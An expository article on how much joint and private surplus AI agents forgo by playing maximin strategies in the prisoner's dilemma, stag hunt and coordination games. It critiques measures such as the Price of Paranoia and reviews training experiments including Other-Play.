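# How much surplus AI agents lose by playing worst-case strategies against cooperative counterparts

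## What worst-case play guarantees and how its cost is measured

One of game theory's oldest recommendations is to plan for the worst. For each of its strategies, an agent works out the lowest average payoff the other side could hold it to, then picks the strategy for which that payoff is highest. This is the maximin strategy, and the payoff it guarantees is the agent's security level. It appeals to people who build software agents because the guarantee holds against any counterpart. But many counterparts mean no harm, and an agent that treats them all as enemies can miss value they could have created together. How much it misses depends on the game, the counterpart and whose losses one counts.

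### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A payoff matrix is the standard way to write down a game between two players. Each row stands for an action of one player, each column for an action of the other, and each cell holds what the two of them get, with the row player's payoff first. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, so it can stand for money, time saved or anything else the player cares about. The most famous matrix is the prisoner's dilemma. These are its usual payoffs, which also appear in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study of language models in 38 different games:

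| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way. The counterpart faces the same payoffs, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 apiece, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

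Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as this one is. Some games have no equilibrium unless players can randomise. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the faces, the loser would have done better by showing the other side. A strategy that randomises over actions is called a mixed strategy, and its value is its expected payoff, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Matching Pennies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, with both players showing heads half the time. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, though it may require mixed strategies. The standard textbook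 *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the full proof.

In a zero-sum game such as Matching Pennies, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two drivers who meet on a road without traffic rules, and need only keep to the same side, have no conflict at all. Mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, lie between these extremes because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. According to *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, virtually every dealing between human beings is mixed-motive. The course also points to the financial incentive to build AI agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, not just friendly. The foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift already under way, from mostly cooperative dealings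 between one model and one user to mixed-motive dealings among many agents.

### What maximin guarantees

In symbols, the security level is

v = max over s of [ min over t of u(s, t) ]

where s runs over the agent's own strategies, mixed ones included, t runs over everything the other side could do, and u(s, t) is the agent's own expected payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest reading it as a sequence. The agent commits to a strategy, the other side sees the strategy (though not how any coin toss will fall), and the other side then does whatever hurts the agent most.

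Their worked example is a game called Battle of the Sexes. A wife and a husband choose separately between two films, and both get nothing if they end up in different cinemas. If they end up together, the wife gets 2 from the film she prefers and 1 from the other, and the husband's payoffs are the reverse. If she goes to her favourite with probability p, she gets 2p on average when her husband goes there too and 1 − p when he goes to the other film. The smaller of these averages is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3. Her security level is therefore 2/3, and she guarantees it by going to the film she likes less two times in three.

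That calculation did not use the husband's payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, count it among maximin's practical merits that a player needs to know only its own payoffs, whereas equilibrium reasoning also requires the other side's. Maximin is also easy to compute, while nobody knows a fast general method for finding mixed equilibria, even with two players. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, emphasizes reliability. An agent that plays its part in an equilibrium can do badly if the others fail to play theirs, and in computer systems, where machines break down, a designer should assume as little as possible about the other agents.

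In two-player zero-sum games, the case for maximin rests on much more than prudence, because planning for the worst case is the same as planning for a competent opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a player's payoff in any equilibrium of such a game equals its security level, v. The equilibrium payoff cannot be below v, because the agent would then gain by switching to maximin. It cannot be above v either, because the opponent's best reply maximises its own payoff and so, in a zero-sum game, minimises the agent's. The agent is therefore already getting the worst case of its equilibrium strategy, and by definition no strategy has a worst case better than v.

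The first half of that proof holds in every game, but the second half requires exactly opposed payoffs. Otherwise, the counterpart's best reply may not be the one that hurts the agent most. For example, a husband who goes to the wrong film to spite his wife gets nothing himself. The worst case is then one possibility among several, and the counterpart often has good reason to avoid it. The prisoner's dilemma is a partial exception, because the counterpart's defection hurts the agent most and gives the counterpart its highest payoff. A maximin agent therefore defects, and its security level is 1.

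### Guarantee, earnings and best reply

What maximin guarantees, what it earns against a particular counterpart, and what the best reply to that counterpart would have earned can differ widely, as a game from Shoham and Leyton-Brown shows. The agent chooses Top or Bottom, and the other player chooses Left or Right. Top gives the agent 100 against Left and slightly less than 1 against Right. Bottom gives 2 against Left and 1 against Right. Maximin picks Bottom, which guarantees 1. If the other player chooses Left, Bottom earns 2, while the best reply, Top, would have earned 100.

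Hargreaves Heap and Seven's paper centers on the difference between a player's security level and its actual payoff. Every equilibrium gives each player at least its security level, which is the usual argument for equilibrium over maximin. But a maximin player often receives more than its security level, so only a comparison of actual payoffs can show whether it would have been better off playing the equilibrium.

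The private loss from maximin is the agent's payoff from its best reply to the counterpart minus its payoff from maximin. In the game just described, it is 98. Game theorists call this regret. It is never negative, and it can be positive even in a zero-sum game. For example, against someone who always shows heads, tossing the coin earns 0 on average and the best reply earns 1.

The joint surplus forgone is the highest total payoff the two players could get in the game minus their total when one plays maximin against a cooperative counterpart. It is always zero in a zero-sum game, because every outcome has the same total. In a mixed-motive game it can be positive, and it does not necessarily rise and fall with the private loss.

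A single round of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Suppose the counterpart will cooperate whatever the agent does. The maximin agent defects and gets 5, the most it could get, so its private loss is zero. If it had cooperated, each player would have got 3. Defecting therefore gives the agent 2 more and the counterpart 3 less, which lowers their total from 6 to 5.

Whether a maximin agent forgoes joint surplus against a cooperator depends on the payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* also includes versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the lone defector gets 6 or 7. With 6, the total is the same whether the agent exploits the cooperator or cooperates with it. With 7, exploitation produces the highest total in the game, so the maximin agent forgoes no joint surplus, although the counterpart does worse than under mutual cooperation.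 Some definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude such cases by requiring that mutual cooperation give the highest total.

### Kinds of cooperative counterpart

A cooperative counterpart is another agent that will do its part toward a jointly better outcome, though its conditions for doing so vary. An unconditional cooperator does its part whatever the first agent does. A conditional cooperator does its part only if the first agent cooperates too. A coordination partner is willing to cooperate, but its effort helps only if both agents choose the same option, as in the films example.

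Maximin loses a different amount against each of them. A conditional cooperator can be modeled in a single round by having the agent move first and the counterpart copy its move, though repeated play gives such a counterpart more moves to respond to. Defection then earns the agent 1, while cooperation would have earned it 3. In the wife's case, the loss depends on which film her husband has chosen.

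| Game and counterpart | Agent's payoff: maximin / best reply | Private loss | Total payoff: maximin / highest | Joint surplus forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperator | 5 / 5 | 0 | 5 / 6 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, counterpart copies the agent's move | 1 / 3 | 2 | 2 / 6 | 4 |
| Films, husband at the wife's favourite | 2/3 / 2 | 4/3 | 1 / 3 | 2 |
| Films, husband at his own favourite | 2/3 / 1 | 1/3 | 2 / 3 | 1 |

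Observed behaviour often doesn't show whether an agent cooperates unconditionally or only while its partner does. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), one model, Qwen, cooperated in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner and collected 300 units, 3 a round. An unconditional cooperator would produce that record, but so would a conditional one whose partner never defected. Designers also can't assume that an agent will be willing to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent reports that language models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma and in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot.

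### Totals and ratios

Adding the two players' payoffs assumes that a unit means the same thing to both, which game theory does not justify. As Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain, a player's payoffs describe its preferences equally well after multiplication by any positive number, but multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 can change which outcome has the highest total. They compare adding payoffs to adding payments in several currencies with no known exchange rates.

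In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting an unconditional cooperator is a joint loss when the players' payoffs count equally, but if one unit to the agent is worth two to the counterpart, it raises the weighted total from 9 to 10. Mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation at any exchange rate, because both players are worse off. Joint totals are much easier to justify when payoffs are in money or seconds of delay than when they represent preferences in general. Private loss avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's own scale.

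The best-known measure built on totals is the price of anarchy. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed it in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a conference paper from a decade earlier, to measure how much a shared system such as a network loses when its users act for themselves. They divided the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. For payoffs, the ratio is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma that is 6/2, or 3.

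Ratios like this need positive payoffs. Shoham and Leyton-Brown introduce the prisoner's dilemma through two internet users whose software either slows down during congestion or does not. Each user has a delay of 1 millisecond if both slow down and 3 milliseconds if neither does. If these delays are written as payoffs of −1 and −3, the totals are −2 and −6, and dividing the best total by the worst gives 1/3, which wrongly suggests that selfishness helped. Dividing the worst total delay by the best, 6 by 2, gives 3.

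Adding a constant to every payoff also changes ratios, although it leaves every player's preferences the same. In the prisoner's dilemma above, adding 1 to each payoff lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 2, and adding 100 instead lowers it to about 1.02. The joint surplus forgone against the unconditional cooperator stays at 1 in both cases. Multiplying every payoff by ten, however, multiplies differences by ten and leaves ratios unchanged. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed a measure that neither change affects. It is the smallest multiple of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff for the best joint outcome to become an equilibrium. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 2, the defector's gain of 2 divided by the pair's loss of 1.

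Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, also warns that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium, which often doesn't happen when an agent plays maximin against a cooperative counterpart. The price of anarchy is a useful benchmark for the surplus lost to ordinary self-interest, but the loss from worst-case play has to be measured from the payoffs the two players actually receive.

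### The break-even probability

All of this takes the counterpart as known. An agent that is unsure can ask how likely cooperation has to be before it beats the safe action. Let G be what the agent gains, relative to the safe action, by cooperating with a counterpart that cooperates, and let H be what it loses by cooperating with one that does not. If the counterpart cooperates with probability q, cooperating is better on average when qG is greater than (1 − q)H, which rearranges to

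q > H / (G + H).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, state the same threshold for games such as the stag hunt, where one action is safe and the other yields more if both players choose it. In one of their examples, the cooperative action yields 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it does not, and the safe action yields 1 regardless. G is therefore 2 and H is 1, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its partner will cooperate is above one in three. The threshold is based only on the agent's own average payoff and leaves out any gain to the partner.

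The formula needs G to be positive, but in the prisoner's dilemma G is negative against an unconditional cooperator. The agent gets 2 less by cooperating than by defecting, so defecting is better however confident it is that the other side will cooperate. If the counterpart instead moves second, and either copies the agent's move or always defects, cooperating gains the agent 2 against a copier and loses it 1 against a defector. The threshold is again one in three, but the agent now has to estimate the chance that the counterpart's cooperation depends on its own, rather than the chance that the counterpart will cooperate.

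## The stag hunt, where one action is safe and the other pays more together

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt gives neither player a reason to exploit a cooperator. The game takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both of them. Both hunters prefer sharing a stag to any other outcome, so the only reason to hunt a hare is doubt that the other will hunt the stag.

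Ganguly and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Counterpart hunts stag | Counterpart hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

### What one cautious hunter costs

Hunting hare gives the agent 2 whatever the counterpart does. If the agent instead hunts stag with probability p, the worst case is a counterpart that hunts hare, and the agent averages 2 − 7p. This is below 2 for any p above 0, so the maximin strategy is always to hunt hare, and the security level is 2.

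Suppose the counterpart hunts the stag. The maximin agent gets 2 instead of 5, and the counterpart gets −5 instead of 5. Their total falls from 10 to −3, a joint loss of 13, of which the counterpart bears 10. An operator who looked only at its own agent's earnings would see less than a quarter of the loss.

If both hunters are cautious, they get 2 each and together forgo 6. If only one is cautious, the pair loses more than twice as much, because they miss the stag and the other hunter also wastes effort pursuing it alone. If the counterpart learned of the agent's caution in time, it could switch to the hare and save 7. The agent gets 2 either way, so its own payoff gives it no reason to warn the counterpart.

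The agent gains 3 by hunting stag with a willing partner and loses 7 by hunting it alone, so it breaks even when its partner has a 0.70 probability of hunting stag. This threshold would be lower if the agent also counted its partner's payoff.

The proportions change with the payoffs. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use 4 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulate a version in which a hare is worth 2 to a hunter whose partner hunts the stag, but 1 if both hunt hares. Ganguly and colleagues list two games besides their main one. They call one Chicken, but it is another stag hunt under their rule that the safe action always pays the same.

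| Shared stag, hare, stag alone | Break-even probability | Private loss against a stag hunter | Joint surplus forgone, one cautious | Joint surplus forgone, both cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, −5 (Ganguly and colleagues) | 0.70 | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| 4, 2, −1 (Ganguly and colleagues) | 0.60 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 0 (Gonzales and colleagues) | 0.50 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3, 2 or 1, 0 (Waldner and colleagues) | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
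| 3, 1, 0 (Ganguly and colleagues) | 0.33 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In three of these games, the maximin agent loses exactly 2 but the pair loses 7, 6 and 5, so the agent's own loss is a poor guide to the joint loss. In Waldner and colleagues' version, the pair loses no more when one hunter is cautious than when both are, because a lone hare hunter gains from having the hares to itself.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

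The stag hunt has three Nash equilibria, so equilibrium reasoning doesn't determine what the hunters should do. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 5 to 2. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hares, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 2 to −5. In the third, each hunts stag 70 percent of the time and averages 2, the same as hunting hares.

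John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed this problem in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which Ganguly and colleagues cite for two ways of ranking equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium. Risk dominance instead depends on how much each player loses by departing from an equilibrium alone. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the stag equilibrium and 7 × 7 = 49 for the hare equilibrium, so hunting hares is risk-dominant.

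A simpler test in a symmetric game like this one is to assume the counterpart is equally likely to choose either action. Hunting stag then yields an average payoff of 0 and hunting hares yields 2, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. The same holds whenever the break-even probability is above one half.

Maximin agrees with risk dominance in this game, but not in every stag hunt. If a shared stag pays 3, a hare pays 1, and hunting stag alone pays 0, then hunting stag against a coin-flipping counterpart averages 1.5, which beats the 1 from a hare. The stag equilibrium is then both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but maximin still picks the hare because hunting stag alone pays 0. Raising the payoff for a shared stag never changes that choice. If it were 5,000 in the original game, the agent would need only a 0.14 percent chance of cooperation to justify hunting stag, and maximin would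 still pick the hare.

### The Price of Paranoia

Ganguly and colleagues presented a measure of this loss, the Price of Paranoia, at a workshop on adaptive and learning agents in May 2026. It is the total payoff when the agent plays rationally divided by the total payoff when it plays maximin, with the partner behaving the same way in both cases. They also define cooperation efficiency, which is the two agents' total payoff minus what two maximin players would get, divided by the largest possible improvement over that maximin total. In the game above, two maximin players get a total of 4 and the highest possible total is 10, so a pair whose total averages 7 has an efficiency of one half.

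The Price of Paranoia breaks down on the paper's own payoffs. With a partner who always hunts stag, rational play gives a total of 10 and maximin gives −3, so the ratio is −3.3. The paper states that the ratio, as tracked during learning, never falls below 1. Cooperation efficiency also leaves its stated range of 0 to 1. For a hare hunter paired with a stag hunter, it is (−3 − 4)/6, or about −1.17.

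The denominator is negative whenever rational play and maximin differ. When a maximin agent meets a partner who hunts stag with probability q, their average total is 4 − 7q, which is negative once q exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. A rational agent hunts stag only when q is above 0.70.

| Chance that the partner hunts stag | Total if the agent hunts stag | Total if the agent plays maximin | Ratio | Difference |
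|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.4 | −1.6 | −4.6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 10 | −3 | −3.3 | 13 |

The difference grows as the partner becomes more reliable, as a measure of missed cooperation should, while the ratio shrinks in magnitude. Adding 5 to every payoff would make the ratio positive, at about 2.9 for a fully reliable partner, but it would then depend on the constant chosen, as the price of anarchy does.

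Ganguly and colleagues describe the Price of Paranoia as the dual of the price of anarchy. In this game, the price of anarchy is 10/4, or 2.5, because both players hunt hares in the worst equilibrium. Two maximin players also hunt hares. Their formula for the gap between floor and ceiling gives the correct value of 6 only if the Price of Paranoia is also 2.5. That requires comparing two stag hunters in the numerator with two hare hunters in the denominator, so the partner's behavior is no longer held fixed and the two prices are equal.

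The name therefore covers two losses, the loss from a single agent's caution when it meets a given partner and the loss to a pair when both are cautious. In the stag hunt, these are 13 and 6. Ganguly and colleagues also state that any learning method achieves at least the total of the worst equilibrium, which is 4 here, but a mismatched pair gets −3.

### Why risk aversion makes cooperation harder to sustain

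Many agents fall between maximin play and indifference to risk. They care about the average payoff but mark down actions with uncertain results. Ganguly and colleagues argue that this caution makes cooperation harder to sustain, even when the designer adds it to protect the agent from an unreliable partner.

Suppose the agent scores each action by its average payoff minus β times its standard deviation, where β (beta) sets how strongly it dislikes risk. The hare always pays 2, so its score is 2. Hunting stag pays 5 with probability q and −5 otherwise. Its average is 10q − 5 and its standard deviation is 10√(q(1 − q)). The agent hunts stag if

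10q − 5 − 10β√(q(1 − q)) > 2,

and adding 5 and dividing by 10 gives

q − β√(q(1 − q)) > 0.70.

With β at 0, this is the ordinary break-even rule. With β at 1, the agent needs q above about 0.94 to choose the stag. Any positive β raises the threshold because the hare carries no risk, so the penalty applies only to the stag.

For these payoffs, Ganguly and colleagues' printed formula gives a new threshold of 0.70 + β√(0.70 × 0.30)/10. The division by 10, the payoff spread between 5 and −5, appears to be extra. Their definitions multiply both the average and the standard deviation by that spread, so it cancels.

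| β | Threshold from the definitions | Threshold from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The error in the printed formula makes the paper's conclusion look weaker than it is. Against a partner who hunts stag 90 percent of the time, the agent would average 4 by hunting stag too. With β at 1, it hunts hare for a payoff of 2 instead, whereas under the printed formula it would cooperate.

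The score above approximates Entropic Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance. In the exact version, β runs from 0 to 1, and the agent scores each action against the least favourable partner within some distance of the one it expects. The distance grows with β. As β approaches 1, the partners within that distance include one who never cooperates, and the rule becomes maximin. The exact measure is more cautious than the approximation. Even with β at 0.1, the agent hunts stag only if it expects its partner to do so at least about 87 percent of the time.

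This matters most when both agents are still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent shifts towards actions with payoffs above its recent average and occasionally tries others to see how they do. When one of two stag hunters tries hunting hare, the other gets −5 and becomes less likely to hunt stag. If either hunter's chance of hunting stag falls below 0.70, hare becomes the better reply for its partner, and each agent's shift towards hare makes the other shift further. Ganguly and colleagues call the region above this threshold the basin of trust and the region below it the basin of fear. A risk-averse score with β at 1 raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.94, which enlarges the basin of fear.

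They also give an equation for the decline, which they describe as an exponential collapse. But in the equation, the chance of cooperation falls towards 0.70 without ever crossing it, so the drop below 0.70 has to come from random variation in what the partner does.

### Damping the lesson instead of the payoff

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that designers should build caution into the learning step and leave the payoffs unchanged. Their algorithm, Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning (RATTL), keeps a running estimate, p, of how often the partner hunts stag. After the agent hunts stag, the algorithm multiplies the learning update by 1/(1 + βσ²), where σ² = p(1 − p). The update barely changes when the partner is predictable, but it shrinks by 20 percent when p is one half and β is 1. The algorithm doesn't shrink updates after the agent hunts hare, because that payoff doesn't depend on the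 partner.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that damping lowers the threshold for cooperation in every such game. Their starting condition supports a narrower claim, because the effect depends on the agent's recent average payoff. Damping lowers the threshold if that average is above 2, the payoff for hunting hare, and raises it if the average is below 2. With β at 1, an agent averaging 5 needs its partner to hunt stag about 63 percent of the time, while one averaging 0 needs about 74 percent. Damping can therefore help a pair keep cooperating, which is the use they emphasise, but it makes cooperation harder to reach for an agent whose recent hunts have gone badly.

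Some of their predicted thresholds also don't match their formula. They print 0.58 for the main game, where the formula gives 0.68, and 0.45 for the game they call Chicken, where it gives 0.55.

### The training experiments

To test RATTL, Ganguly and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes in a repeated stag hunt. At every step, they drew a new partner strategy from a normal distribution and converted it into valid probabilities. They compared three learners: RATTL with β = 1, which reduces how much the agent learns from hunting stag; RATTL with β = −1, which increases it; and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does neither.

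The damped learner hunted stag more than 92 percent of the time and the amplified one about 10 percent. For PPO, the main text gives about 63 percent and the appendix about 75 percent. These are the scores, with the product of the two prices added:

| Learner | Random noise in rewards | Price of Paranoia | Price of anarchy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATTL, β = 1 | No | 2.88 | 1.85 | 5.33 |
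| PPO | No | 2.51 | 2.13 | 5.35 |
| RATTL, β = −1 | No | 1.27 | 4.23 | 5.37 |
| RATTL, β = 1 | Yes | 2.93 | 1.82 | 5.33 |
| PPO | Yes | 2.49 | 2.14 | 5.33 |
| RATTL, β = −1 | Yes | 1.34 | 3.96 | 5.31 |

The Price of Paranoia and the price of anarchy multiply to about 5.3 in every row, so each can be worked out from the other and they count as one piece of evidence. The price of anarchy, as Ganguly and colleagues define it, depends only on the game, so it can't change with the learner. Their figures make sense if the Price of Paranoia column is the learner's total divided by a fixed floor, and the other column is the best total divided by the learner's total. The product is then the best total divided by the floor. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and a floor equal to the total for two hare hunters, the product would be 2.5, so the experiments must have used different payoffs or a different floor.

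On this reading, the damped learner captured about 43 percent of the possible improvement over the floor, against 35 percent for PPO and 6 percent for the amplified learner. These differences are real, but even the best result is far from the near-perfect cooperation that Ganguly and colleagues report, which measures how often the agent itself hunts stag. The partner limits what the pair can achieve. If the random draw favors neither action, the partner hunts stag half the time on average. At payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, the best reply to such a partner is to hunt hares, and an agent that keeps hunting stag gives up 2 a round. A high rate of stag hunting is therefore a success only if the partner hunts stag often enough to justify it.

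A separate experiment compared levels of risk aversion over 200 episodes, with partner noise of 0, 20 and 40 percent. At 40 percent noise, the learners labelled risk-averse (β of 1 and 2) ended up hunting stag only about half the time, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking learners stayed above 90 percent. This fits the threshold calculation, since a learner using a risk-averse score should abandon the stag sooner.

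The inconsistent risk labels make it hard to combine the two experiments. In the comparison of risk levels, β = 1 is labeled risk-averse and does badly, while in the test of RATTL, β = 1 is labeled risk-seeking and does best. This may be because β acts on payoffs in one experiment and on the size of each learning update in the other. But the labels also conflict within RATTL, because Ganguly and colleagues call negative values of β risk-seeking when they define the method and risk-averse when they test it. The experiments are easier to interpret by what each setting did. Shrinking the learning updates from stag hunts was associated with more stag hunting, and marking down uncertain payoffs was associated with less.

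### A stag hunt on a grid

Gonzales and colleagues tested cautious learners in a stag hunt where two agents move around a 9 by 9 grid for 75 steps. The agents pick up a resource by walking over it, and they collect payoffs when they are next to each other, both are carrying something, and at least one chooses to interact. If both carry stags, each gets 4. An agent carrying a hare gets 2 whatever the other carries, while an agent carrying a stag gets 0 if the other has a hare. Both then return to a starting point empty-handed, so a pair can meet several times in an episode.

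The break-even probability for one meeting is exactly 0.50, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant on the payoffs alone. Gonzales and colleagues nevertheless call the hare outcome risk-dominant. The map makes hares easier to reach, since they are close to the starting points and the stags are in the corners.

Each learner plans against a partner who may behave somewhat worse than expected, with a setting called τ (tau) controlling how much worse. None of the learners plays pure maximin. Gonzales and colleagues trained each pair for 5,000 episodes and compared the results with two methods that don't allow for a worse partner. Some pairs settled on stags and others on hares. In their theory, a larger τ means more caution, and an infinite τ means planning for the worst case, but in their experiments the low settings are the cautious ones.

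Pairs that settled on stags earned team returns near 60, while the most cautious pairs settled on hares and earned near 20. The two comparison methods also learned to hunt stag, with returns in between. When both agents were cautious, they lost about two thirds of the available return, more than the half that the 2-to-1 payoffs alone would explain. They must also have met less often or brought mismatched resources more often. Gonzales and colleagues used a single random seed, so luck in one training run could have decided a given pair's result.

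They then made partners unreliable by having them, with some probability at each step, ignore their training and take a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction. The cautious pairs kept most of their return at every noise level, while returns for the stag hunters and both comparison methods dropped sharply. Gonzales and colleagues fairly present this as a trade-off between performance and robustness, but they plot the share of its noise-free return that each pair keeps. A pair that starts near 60 has to lose two thirds of its return before it earns less than a cautious pair that starts near 20 and loses nothing.

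Caution reduced returns much less in the paper's other test, a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two agents share a small kitchen and deliver onion soup. All the cautious learners reached team returns similar to those of the risk-neutral method. When the partner took a fixed action 30 percent of the time, the moderately cautious learners kept 60 to 80 percent of their return, while the least cautious learners and both comparison methods kept less than 40 percent. Neither agent in the kitchen has an option like hunting hares, which earns the same reward whatever the other does, so caution can't lead it to choose that over cooperating.

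## Coordination games with many equilibria

In many tasks, an action is worth something only if the other side picks the matching action, so there is no safe choice like hunting hare in a stag hunt. Two friends who lose each other in a city, for example, have to choose the same meeting place. A maximin agent can guarantee itself a positive expected payoff in such games only by randomising, and the more options there are, the more surplus it loses by doing so.

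### Options that are all equally good

Suppose an agent and its partner each pick one of n options, and each gets 1 if they pick the same one and 0 if they don't. The worst partner picks whichever option the agent is least likely to pick. The agent therefore maximizes its guaranteed expected payoff by picking every option with the same probability, which gives it a security level of 1/n.

An agent playing the worst-case strategy chooses uniformly among the n options, so it averages 1/n against every partner, even one who has picked the same option every day for years. The best reply to that partner earns 1, so the agent loses 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 with two options, 0.9 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. The partner loses the same amount, so the joint surplus lost is twice as large.

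The game also has many equilibria, since both players can settle on the same option or randomise evenly over the same group of options. With ten options there are 1,023 equilibria, with payoffs ranging from 1 down to 0.1. In the worst, both players randomise over all ten options and each earns 0.1, which is what maximin guarantees. Maximin therefore loses nothing relative to the worst equilibrium, but it loses 90 percent of the payoff from the best reply to a partner who always picks the same option.

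Repetition helps if the agent is willing to rely on its partner's past choices. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method from Craig Boutilier, in which agents randomise until they happen to match and then stay with the option that worked. Over 100 rounds with ten options, agents that do this average about 91 points each, while an agent that randomises every round averages 10. But staying with one option gives up the worst-case guarantee, because a hostile partner could wait for the agent to settle and then switch.

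### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study a version in which one option stands out. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward, and otherwise nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine look alike and have no labels, so the strangers have no way to settle on one of them.

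A maximin agent pulls the tenth lever slightly more often than each of the others, to make up for its lower reward. If it pulls that lever with probability 1/9.1 (about 11 percent) and each of the other nine with probability 0.9/9.1 (about 9.9 percent), it averages 0.099 whatever its partner does. Two players who each pull one of the nine at random average slightly more, 0.11. But if both pull the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, each gets 0.9.

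Pulling the tenth lever beats maximin when the chance that the partner pulls it too is above 0.099/0.9, or about 11 percent. This threshold is much lower than the 70 percent in the main stag hunt above. Against a partner who follows the convention, the maximin agent gives up 0.80 for a guarantee of only 0.099.

The usual way to train agents for cooperative games is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. In the lever game, two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers, nine of which are worth 1.0 and the tenth 0.9. Self-play copies learn to agree on an arbitrary one of the nine, which doesn't help them coordinate with other partners. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the nine levers for the copy in each training game. If the agent pulls one of the nine, its copy might pull any of them, so that choice earns 0.11 on average.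 Relabelling doesn't affect the tenth lever, because no other lever has the same value, so pulling it earns 0.9. Over 30 training runs, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs, while self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

Other-Play averages over the relabellings, but an agent that planned for the worst one would also pull the tenth lever, which gives a reward of 0.9 under every relabelling. An agent that plans for the worst loses only 0.1 of the highest reward if it is unsure just of its partner's labels, but about 0.9 if it allows for anything the partner could do.

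Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must exchange hints. The highest possible score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, then compared each agent's score with its training partner to its score with agents from other runs of the same method. The extra task in the table trains the agent to predict whether a card is playable.

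| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play lowered scores very little with familiar partners and raised them a lot with strangers. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. The self-play bot came from an earlier project, so other differences between the bots may explain part of the gap.

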